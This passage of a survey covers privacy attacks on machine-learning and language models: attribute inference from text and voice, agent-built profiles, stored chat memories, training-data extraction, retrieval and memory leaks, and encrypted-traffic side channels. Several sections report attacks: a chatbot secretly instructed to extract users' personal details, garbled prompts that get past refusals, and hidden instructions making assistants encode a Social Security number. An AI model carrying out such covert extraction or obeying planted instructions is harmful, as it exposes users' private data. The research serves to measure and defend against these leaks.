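Suppose an attacker names a diagnosis for one patient in 100 and is right 90% of the time. The attack's score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.79. If the baseline is right for half of all patients, its score is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.58. Francis and Wagner treat a loss below 0.5 as safe and a loss above 0.75 as serious, so this attack would need a closer look. If the same attacker had to guess about everyone and was right 52% of the time, the loss would be 0.04.

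They compared their measure with an older one that requires the attacker to guess about everyone and uses the attack itself as the baseline. They ran 8,883 attacks on nine datasets after swapping 20% of the values between records. About a quarter of the attacks posed no danger by the older measure but a possible or serious risk by theirs. This disagreement does not prove that the new measure is right, because the researchers had no independent record of which attacks were harmful.

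Francis and Wagner's baseline assumes an attacker who has every record except the target's, because they want to measure only what the target's own record reveals. Their measure would probably show no loss for the white-box attacker with 50 known records, even though access to the model doubled that attacker's success. Someone who agrees with Cormode could keep the formula but train the baseline on the data a real attacker is likely to have.

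### Models that fill gaps in meter readings

For some kinds of model, a person's own record does seem to matter. *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models* (Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau, 2026) studies networks that fill gaps in a series of measurements, such as a household's electricity use. The provider sells this gap-filling as a service. The attacker submits a series with one stretch hidden and tries to infer from the model's reconstruction whether that stretch contained a peak. A peak in electricity use might show that someone was at home.

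The researchers paired this with a membership test. The attacker needs the full series for this test, and compares the model's error on the hidden stretch with that of a reference model of similar quality that was not trained on the private data:

ratio = error of the model under attack / error of the reference model

A low ratio suggests that the attacked model has memorised the series. Dividing by the reference model's error adjusts for stretches that are easy for any model to fill in.

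The attacker's inferences about peaks had a precision of 78% overall and 90% for the series that the membership test picked out. With census and hospital records, by contrast, attackers did about equally well on people inside and outside the training data. Taleb and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes over the data without dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, so a more carefully trained service might memorise less.

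## Language models that infer personal attributes from conversation, 2023 to 2026

The attacks on hospital and census models needed a model trained on a particular set of people, and most also needed records of other people to learn from. An attack that uses a large language model needs neither. Suppose Maria, who keeps her diabetes secret, mentions on a forum, under a pseudonym, that she counts the carbohydrates in her lunch and keeps a carton of juice in her desk for emergencies. Anyone can paste her comments into a chatbot and ask about the author's health. The model can infer from these details that she has diabetes because its training data included a great deal of text about the disease, even if it included no record about Maria.

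A language model's guess about a writer's personal attributes resembles imputation, except that the attacker no longer has to collect data on the population. The leak would probably be close to zero by Yeom and colleagues' measure of attribute advantage, since the guess works equally well on people whose writing was not in the training data.

### Guesses from Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of language models' ability to infer personal attributes from text. The researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, from forums where people were likely to mention personal details. They read the comments themselves and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes of each commenter. They kept the 1,066 labels, about two per profile, of which they were at least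 "quite certain".

They then gave the comments to nine language models with a fixed prompt. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes an adapted version. The prompt casts the model as an expert investigator, sets up a guessing game about the author of some Reddit comments, and asks for step-by-step reasoning and three guesses. The attack requires only this prompt and the comments. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

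GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users. They also cover only the attributes that a reader could work out, so they do not mean that comments expose 85% of a typical user's attributes. Unlike the models, the human readers could search the web and see which forum a comment came from, and they needed the forum's name to assign 51 of the labels. GPT-4 inferred many of these from the text alone.

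The biggest change was in the time and money needed to infer attributes. The researchers spent about 112 hours labeling profiles, or 13 minutes per profile, and they estimate that a model does the same work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

Later systems reach similar accuracy on other data. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on SynthPAI, a set of artificial Reddit-style comments labelled with the same eight attributes, and 84.6% on a second collection, PANDORA. The system also records which posts led to each guess.

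### Chatbots that steer the conversation

An attacker who runs a chatbot can steer conversations toward personal information. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly finding out where the user lived and the user's age and sex. In each round, the chatbot wrote a private note on what it had learned, then a friendly reply designed to draw out more. The user would see only the reply. Like a classifier trained to encode a hidden attribute in its scores, the chatbot does its advertised job while collecting information for its operator.

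The researchers considered it unethical to test the chatbot on real people, so a second copy of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal their location, age or sex. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot was right 59.2% of the time overall, with 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex. The result for sex is not much better than chance, but naming the right location 60% of the time is a substantial leak. Real people might be more suspicious than the simulated users, or more talkative.

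### Voices, transcripts and photographs

Some models now accept speech as input and can use the sound of a voice as well as the words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, played 22,064 recordings to 13 such models and asked them about each speaker. Most recordings came from public lectures, and the researchers checked each speaker's details against published biographies and other records.

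Nine models that the benchmark lists as open-source identified the speaker's gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average. Their averages for the other seven attributes, which included age, income and health, ranged from 15% to 43%. One model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, got income right for 61% of recordings and education for 58%, but social class for only 8%. No model exceeded 50% on health. When the researchers supplied transcripts instead of recordings, accuracy fell below chance, so the models must have been using the voice.

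A transcript reveals something about the speaker. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of podcast transcripts and asked whether the speakers were the same person or shared an attribute. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches are equal. Random guessing scores 50%.

GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B had error rates of 25% to 29% in recognising a speaker across transcripts from different episodes. Their error rates were 38% and 42% in judging whether two speakers were of the same sex, and they did little better than chance on age. Comparing two strangers is harder than guessing one person's sex, so these figures may understate what a model could infer about an individual. Speaker recognition may be the greater risk, because an attacker who links an anonymous transcript to a named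 podcaster can look up that person's sex, age and other attributes.

Photographs also contain clues. *Position* warns that language models can work out precise locations from photographs that seem anonymous.

### Profiles for under three dollars

Staab and colleagues assumed an attacker who already had the target's comments. An agent, a language model that can search the web and open pages by itself, can also collect the material. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from a small amount of information, typically a person's full name and employer or university. It searches public sites, filters out irrelevant pages, resolves contradictions and assembles a profile. Each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. More than 90% of the facts in the profiles were accurate, though this figure does not account for facts the agent missed.

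Chen and colleagues give an example of how an agent could identify an anonymous user from several harmless sources. A student posts a conference's acceptance email with the name and paper title hidden, and says it is for a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city the student is posting from, which has only one university. The agent searches the conference's public list of accepted papers for a first author from that university and finds the student's name.

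An agent can sometimes find personal information directly, without inferring it. *Position* describes a query in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Such facts are often the answers to security questions that websites use for resetting passwords.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

The company that runs a chatbot already has its users' conversations. *Position* reports that, as of September 2025, Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default, and Anthropic was about to extend storage from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of having their chats used for training. A provider could run Staab and colleagues' prompt on these stored conversations at any time.

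Some providers also store what they learn about users. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, which let ChatGPT carry facts about a user from one chat to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference, 2026) examined the archives of 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Sixty-five users' archives contained a total of 2,050 memories.

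Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these memories, and ChatGPT created the other 96% without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few. They then used GPT-4o to classify the contents. It classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data, as EU law defines it, and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, most often about health. It also found psychological detail in 52%, mainly about what users wanted, but also about their emotions and beliefs. One memory records a fear of failure in major career decisions. Two researchers who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time on psychological content but only 74% on personal data, so the 28% is a rough estimate.

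Most of these memories repeated what users had said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each one with the user's messages and earlier memories.

| Relation to what the user wrote | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 84%, for memories grounded in the user's words, but it is based on counting matching words, which does not measure whether a memory means the same thing as the original message. By the table's measure, about 290 of the 2,050 memories were inferences and another 185 or so had little or no support, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been choosing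 music for someone else. If a user asks about insulin for a relative, the same kind of guess could put a false diagnosis in the user's profile.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, gave a similar result. It examined 7,051 memories from 766 people and found that 95% were created without an explicit request. Zaman and Hoque report health disclosures in 41% of the memories. This is probably too high, because their software also gave 82% of the memories its lowest risk score, which was meant only for text with no personal health data. By that score, at most 18% contain health data. Zaman and Hoque also point out that the system recorded temporary complaints as lasting traits. For example, if a user asked about a cough once, the system could store a memory that described the cough as persistent.

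Both studies describe a system that is no longer the default. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that reads across many chats and continually revises ChatGPT's information about the user. An earlier version had supplemented the saved memories since April 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users now see a prose profile, with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of facts.

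This makes it harder to check what the system has inferred. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the profile is a high-level summary and may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. Depending on the user's plan and region, those details can come from files and connected email as well as chats. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again does not delete the original source. Users can turn memory off, use temporary chats that create no memories, or, where available, switch back to the old list. Zaman and Hoque found that the data OpenAI let users download in September 2026 no longer seemed to contain individual memories, so researchers may be unable to repeat either study on the new system.

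### How well people foresee an inference

Users can protect themselves only if they notice what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 adults in the United States notice what text reveals. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI and judged which of the eight attributes a language model could infer from each. The researchers had chosen comments that they expected to reveal one attribute.

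Participants recognised the exposed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone answering at random. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% of participants spotted all four exposed attributes, while 14% missed every one. Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots. Participants knew that each comment revealed something, so people chatting normally would probably notice less.

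### Why removing names and adding noise do little

Adding noise to a model's answers protects data that the provider keeps behind the model, but it doesn't stop an attacker who already has the text and can run an open model without noise on a private computer. In 2023, guesses by the open model Llama 2 already matched 66% of the Reddit labels. Training a model with differential privacy would limit what it revealed about any one person in its training data, but the model would still learn general facts, such as where drivers make hook turns, that can reveal where a writer lives.

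Removing names and places from the text helps only when the writer has stated a fact outright. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that deletes names, places, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected. The next table covers the five attributes the tool could handle, grouped by how hard the human readers found each inference.

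| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4, original text | GPT-4, after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The tool worked best on the easiest cases, where people had more or less stated the answer. It also helped at level 4, where the clue was often a name a reader could look up, such as that of a local event. It was much less effective against clues from dialect and habits, although the last row covers at most 20 labels.

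### What rewriting achieves

Rewriting can remove clues that a name filter misses. Wang, Taft and colleagues told participants which attribute each comment exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. They gave ChatGPT the same task and also tested Rescriber, which finds personal information in prompts and replaces it with a placeholder or a vaguer term.

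| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that prevented the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, with vaguer terms | 12% |

The figures for Rescriber cover only the 78% of comments in which it found anything to change, so its overall success was lower still.

Participants often changed the wording but left the clue in place. A taxi driver wrote that people had respected "me driving them around more" after the driver turned 30. One participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the occupation. ChatGPT's rewrite removed the driving altogether, which prevented the inference. In another case, ChatGPT changed "Munich's Residenz" to "a famous palace" but kept the ghost of an executed monarch, which was enough to identify the city. A participant prevented that inference by writing instead about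 an executed man at a local ghost-story spot.

The researchers compared the strategies used in 124 of the participants' rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked 37% of the time. Leaving out the revealing words worked 63% of the time, using a more general term 67%, and making the statement ambiguous 71%, though only about 14 rewrites used ambiguity. The researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures where they could, so these rates show which strategies work better but overstate how often each would succeed in practice.

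Khan and colleagues suggest using GraphProfiler's record of revealing posts to choose which posts to rewrite, so that users don't have to rewrite them all. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that shortening the text also helps somewhat. When only 50 words of a transcript were released, the best models were worse at recognising speakers but could still do it.

Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite questions before they reach ChatGPT. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the rewritten questions did not link the sensitive fact to the user. Rewriting may stop ChatGPT from storing the fact as a statement about the user, but anyone who sees the question can still guess why the user asked it.

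### What refusals achieve

Providers can train their models to refuse requests to profile people. In Staab and colleagues' 2023 tests, the models from Meta and OpenAI never refused, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% of requests and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

Refusals were more common in some of the voice models that Wang, Lin and colleagues tested. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about a speaker's weight, 94% of those about income and 63% of those about gender. Gemini-2.5-Flash refused 61% of questions about income but under 2% about gender, which it identified correctly 94% of the time. Most of the open-source models almost never refused. An attacker can choose one of these models, so refusals by the leading companies' models mainly deter casual users.

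A provider can also instruct an assistant not to reveal sensitive facts in the messages it writes for a user. Huang and colleagues compared such instructions with ordinary ones. The table shows how often, after correction for chance, the language model playing the recipient had the sensitive fact among its top three guesses for at least one of five replies.

| Assistant | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to protect privacy |
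|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 61.3% | 37.4% |

Under the stricter instructions, the assistants met the users' stated needs almost as often as before. The instructions were much better at preventing open disclosure than at preventing hints. DeepSeek's model, for instance, named the secret in 34% of cases under ordinary instructions and in 2.9% under the stricter ones.

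### Whether the inference is itself the harm

Huang and colleagues count any inference of a sensitive attribute by an outsider as a privacy violation, whether the message states the attribute or only implies it, because the outsider cannot unlearn it. Their test is narrower than this definition, since it includes only tasks that the assistant could have completed without revealing the attribute. For example, an assistant can ask a hotel whether a room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine.

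Chen and colleagues argue that the harm comes from moving information from one setting to another. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting and that using it elsewhere can break those norms. For example, a university that announces a prize does not expect a stranger to combine the announcement with the winner's holiday photographs. On this view, it is acceptable for a chatbot to use Maria's questions about carbohydrates to suggest recipes, but not for her insurer to use them to set her premium, even though both make the same inference.

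The opposing view is that language models only automate what an attentive reader could always do. Staab and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that such profiling was possible before their work. Their data support this, since a person had made every inference they scored. McSherry's distinction between secrets and inferable facts also supports this view, because Maria published the clues herself.

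This argument is right about what a single reader can do, but it leaves out scale. At 13 minutes per profile, an insurer would need about 215,000 hours of staff time to read the comments of a million customers, so few insurers would try. A model that works 240 times faster would need about 900 hours, and several copies could share the work. Many people who post under a pseudonym have relied on nobody taking the trouble to study them.

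Users disagree about how much this matters. After Wang, Taft and colleagues showed participants what a model could infer from the four comments, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four, while 28% were not concerned about any. The comments were artificial, and people may feel differently about their own. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) therefore studies how people judge inferences drawn from their own chat histories, and points out that the inferences that threaten privacy are also central to personalizing an assistant.

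## Language model answers that disclose stored data, 2021 to 2026

Maria never stated her diabetes diagnosis, so a chatbot that reads her forum comments has to infer it. Other systems already store such a fact, and their answers can repeat it or reveal it indirectly. The fact may be stored in any of four places.

| Where the fact is | How it got there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | The model memorised it in training | A discharge letter the model can recite |
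| Retrieved documents | The system searched for material on the user's question | A patient's file, fetched to answer a question about appointments |
| Saved memory | The system kept it from earlier conversations | A note that the user takes insulin |
| Hidden instructions | The service's operator placed it before the user's message | A customer's account details |

In the last three cases, the fact is in the context, the text a model reads before it answers. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes a model acting as a data store, which recites training text, from one acting as an inference engine, which deduces personal attributes. If a provider keeps Maria's record out of its system, the system cannot repeat the record but may still deduce her diagnosis from other information. Successful disclosure of a stored fact is also easier to recognise than successful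 inference, because population statistics cannot explain how a model produced her exact phone number, but a correct diagnosis may be a good guess based on them.

### Memorised training text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text, including personal information, from OpenAI's GPT-2. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), they had the model write a large amount of text, then used membership inference to pick out the passages it had probably memorised. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from various models. ChatGPT's safety training made this harder, but they got around it with simple, repetitive prompts.

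Providers have since tried to prevent such leaks, with mixed results. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried hundreds or thousands of randomly garbled versions of the request. In the best runs, Claude reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and GPT-4.1 about 4% of it. Most of the experiments, which included other books, recovered 10% or less of the text. Famous books appear in training data many times, so these results are weak evidence of the risk to one patient's letter.

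*Leak It* (2026) tested the risk to individuals more directly. The researchers took 500 documents from the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models, each containing an email address or a phone number. They gave the model the text just before the identifier, which an attacker would need to have already, and sampled 32 continuations. A model might produce a very common address after any text, so they repeated the test with text from elsewhere and excluded identifiers that also appeared there. The 6.9-billion-parameter model leaked 83 of the 500 identifiers. The rate was 36% in code and configuration files and 12% in ordinary prose.

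*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows why tests for extraction need controls. Researchers had earlier cited a model's reproduction of a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as evidence of extraction. The same procedure made Llama 2 reproduce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Text from outside the training data therefore provides a baseline for extraction, much as imputation does for attribute inference.

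### Models fine-tuned on private records

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own records. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Data Privacy* that fine-tuning carries more risk than the original training because the datasets are much smaller and developers often run through them several times. In careful tests, most membership attacks, which try to determine whether a particular text was used in training, do no better than guessing on a language model's original training data, largely because that training usually goes through each text only once.

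Repetition makes extraction easier, but there is no safe number of repetitions. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of repetitions at which extraction began differed between models and, for several models, between training runs.

At OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found that it matters even more whether the model can copy the secret from its input. They planted invented secrets, known as canaries, in fine-tuning data. In one experiment, a model learned to sort bank customers' messages by subject. Each of the 64 canaries included a customer's name and a four-digit reference code, and the model had to give the code in its reply. After training, the researchers removed the code from the input and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned them. They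 measured memorisation as

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank of the true code)

Exposure is about 13.3 if the true code ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th. When the input hid the code during training, the true code typically ranked first after 16 repetitions. When the input showed the code, the model learned to copy it instead of memorising it, and the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions, equivalent to a rank of about 4,400th or worse.

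This could affect a hospital that trains a model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. If the hospital deletes the diagnoses from the notes but leaves them in the letters, the model can produce the right diagnosis only by guessing or by memorising which patient had it.

In a smaller model trained to rewrite emails, a canary's code was also easier to recover when the canary appeared later in training. Moving its eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth improved the true code's typical rank from about 1,040th to about 90th. Adding other canaries could also make a code easier to recover. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore warn that low leakage under one set of conditions is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

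The language of the records may also affect how much a model discloses. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical text in four languages and prompted them with five words at a time. The Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 different training passages and the English one fewer than 1,000. The researchers attribute this gap to the structure of the languages, but they started from a different pre-trained model for each language, which could also explain it.

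### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents for each question and add the results to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the results include a sensitive record, the model has access to it when it answers, whether or not it memorised anything in training.

Systems that search stored data to answer a question often retrieve more than the question requires. In one *RAGLeak* (2026) example, a user asks for the dates of a golf championship, and the system retrieves an email that also contains email addresses, a physical address and several phone numbers. The normal reply gives only the dates. The paper shows that a supplier could secretly alter the model to pass on the other details in disguised form.

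*PrivacyBench* (2025) measured how often assistants disclose secrets without such tampering. The researchers gave assistants document collections that contained secrets and held conversations designed to draw the secrets out. The search step retrieved a document containing a secret 62.8% of the time, leaving only the model to keep the secret out of the answer. Without specific privacy instructions, the assistants disclosed a secret in 15.8% of the conversations. GPT-5-Nano averaged 6.3%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash disclosed secrets in 26.6% of conversations that asked for them directly.

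Stricter search filters partly protect stored data. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) tested a filter that admits only documents that closely match the question. When the filter was strict enough to exclude about half the relevant documents, the attack still scored 24.6% on one of the paper's measures of extraction.

### Saved memory

An assistant's saved memory creates a similar risk. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) describes MEXTRA as the first attack to systematically extract users' private queries from an agent's memory by prompts alone. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that a malicious tool connected to the agent can extract stored records even when the provider keeps each user's memory separate. The tool extracted up to 80% of the records, or 47% when users triggered it only 20 times.

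These attacks make the system disclose its stored memories. Fairoze and colleagues measured how much can also be inferred about memories from replies that never mention them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 routine tasks with random selections from a set of 15 memories in its context, all from one user's profile. They then trained a small model to predict from a reply whether a particular memory had been in the context.

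| Method | Memories present that it detected | Absent memories it wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Language model looking for explicit mentions | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Trained model | 63.8% | 31.9% |
| Trained model, at a stricter threshold | 14.0% | 2.4% |

At the stricter threshold, the trained model found about six more memories in every hundred than a search for explicit mentions did. The effect is real but small, and the test measured only whether a memory was present, not its content.

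### Secrets revealed by avoidance

Fairoze and colleagues found much larger leaks when the secret was a number. They told eight commercial models to keep a number secret, then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers. Every model refused to state the secret when asked directly. But many also avoided it in their lists, so an attacker could work it out partly from what was missing. Users of the old statistical databases could similarly learn a debt from an auditor's refusal.

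The researchers trained a decoder for each model. The best attacks recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude. They did no better than chance against GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on secrets of four or more digits. With Claude, the decoder identified 5% of digits after a short instruction to protect the number, but 64% after a long, emphatic policy.

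These are best-case results from many combinations of prompts and decoders. The attacker had to know the secret's length, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

A more active attacker can tell the assistant how to signal the secret. In another experiment, the researchers sent an assistant hidden instructions to encode the digits of a US Social Security number as exclamation marks. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model disclosed the number when the researchers asked for it directly.

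### Decisions based on hidden records

A system can leak a stored fact without writing text. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, chooses from a fixed list of answers, gives the probability of a "yes" or assigns a score. An application sends it a "state" that combines private records with a user's message. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether Jev's decisions reveal those records.

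In the test, Jev sends customers' requests to billing, technical support or delivery. The attacker writes a message asking for billing if the customer has heart disease and technical support otherwise, then sends a second message with the two teams swapped. If the decision swaps too, the attacker infers whether the customer has heart disease; otherwise, the attacker makes no guess. The researchers tried this on 200 invented records for each of four attributes: gender, age group, heart disease and ethnicity.

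The attack recovered the right value every time from Jev's decisions alone, so hiding Jev's probabilities would not have helped. NanoJev, a separate open model that the researchers could train themselves, never changed its decisions in the way the attack required. When the attacker could also see NanoJev's probabilities, the attacker guessed gender correctly 73% of the time but heart disease only 51% of the time, where random guessing would be right half the time.

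The customer's record contains the diagnosis, and the attacker's message makes the decision depend on it. Wang and colleagues call this attribute inference, although Jev does not deduce anything about the customer's health. Imputation would have been no better than guessing here, because the rest of each record was neutral. An application can prevent this leak by leaving the diagnosis out of the state. The attack is also harmless if the state contains only the attacker's own data.

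The researchers tested membership inference only on NanoJev, because they did not control Jev's training data. The attack used a shadow model, and its AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 across three tasks. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 22.4% of the training records for one task but less than 4% for the other two. Its accuracy was 61% to 73%, lower than the 80% it would have scored by always answering "member".

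### Token probabilities and hidden instructions

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and some services also return the probabilities of the possible next tokens. These probabilities depend on everything in the context, including any hidden prompt (instructions the user cannot see), so two hidden prompts may lead to the same reply but different probabilities. In 2023 Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the probabilities to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

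Fairoze and colleagues note that such attacks typically need the model's raw scores or other internal numbers. A service that returns only text withholds them, but an attacker can estimate some of the probabilities by sending the same request many times and counting how often each reply appears, as in the label-only attacks on classifiers.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece of data:

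size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or an internet provider, can record the sizes of the packets that carry a model's reply and the time between them. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the packet sizes to work out the length of each token and reconstruct plausible replies.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of a conversation from its encrypted traffic. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions from the traffic and tested them on wordings not used in training. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision with the share of target conversations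 found.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. For nine of these, projected precision fell to 10.5% or less when the observer tried to find half. One false alarm among roughly 2,300 unrelated questions would cause a drop of that size, so the projections of 100% precision depend on a limited test having produced none. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also tested only one topic, and questions about another, such as insulin, might be easier or harder to recognise.

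These services can also leak information through the timing of their replies. To reply faster, some systems guess several tokens ahead and then check them, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these bursts to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent, with over 75% accuracy at a low randomness setting. Services may also reuse earlier computation when two prompts begin the same way. An attacker who submits a guessed beginning and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that someone else recently sent a prompt with that beginning. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying replies to suspicious requests to hide the time saved by reuse.

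### How providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI now adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, which disguises token lengths. Microsoft adopted the same method and Mistral a similar one. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

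In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o-mini, the padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the attack no longer a practical risk, and the earlier projections support this view despite the high score. For a model with a score of 93.4%, the projected precision was only 2.3% when the observer tried to find a tenth of the target conversations, so nearly all the alarms would have been false. A better classifier or more training data could change this.

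Sending tokens in larger groups also helps, though not reliably. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most models tested. But the attack scored 99% against Alibaba's models, which already sent about four tokens at a time.

Unprotected systems still leak information about prompts. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) inferred which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They ran open models on their own server, so they did not test the providers' fixes. Each category had only ten different prompts, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those prompts.

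Microsoft advises concerned users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, and choose either providers that have added protections or services that do not stream replies.

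## Predictions with a mathematical privacy guarantee, 2016 to 2026

Private prediction comes with a proof that it will withstand better attacks, unlike padding a chatbot's packets or distorting a classifier's scores. The provider trains its model in the ordinary way, keeps the model secret, and adds enough noise to each answer to satisfy a guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output.

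It is hard to know how much noise is enough because, for most neural networks, nobody can calculate how far one patient's record could move a prediction. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so the best-known solution turns each prediction into a count.

### A vote among teachers

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, called their method PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. A hospital could use it for a readmission model as follows:

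1. It splits its 50,000 records at random into 100 sets of 500, with no record in more than one set.
2. It trains a separate model, called a teacher, on each set.
3. For each query, every teacher votes for a label.
4. The system adds random noise to each label's vote count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count.

Maria's record is in only one teacher's training set, so it can change at most one vote, whatever kind of model the teachers are. This holds whether someone removes her record or changes only her diagnosis, so the guarantee covers both cases with the same epsilon.

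Suppose 70 teachers vote "high risk" and 30 vote "low risk", and the system adds Laplace noise with a scale of 20, as in the paper's experiments. With two labels, the probability that the noise reverses the result is

(2 + g/b) / (4 × e^(g/b))

where g is the gap in votes and b is the scale of the noise. The last column of the table gives the probability if Maria's record makes one teacher switch from the majority to the minority.

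| Vote | Gap | Majority label released | After one teacher switches |
|---|---|---|---|
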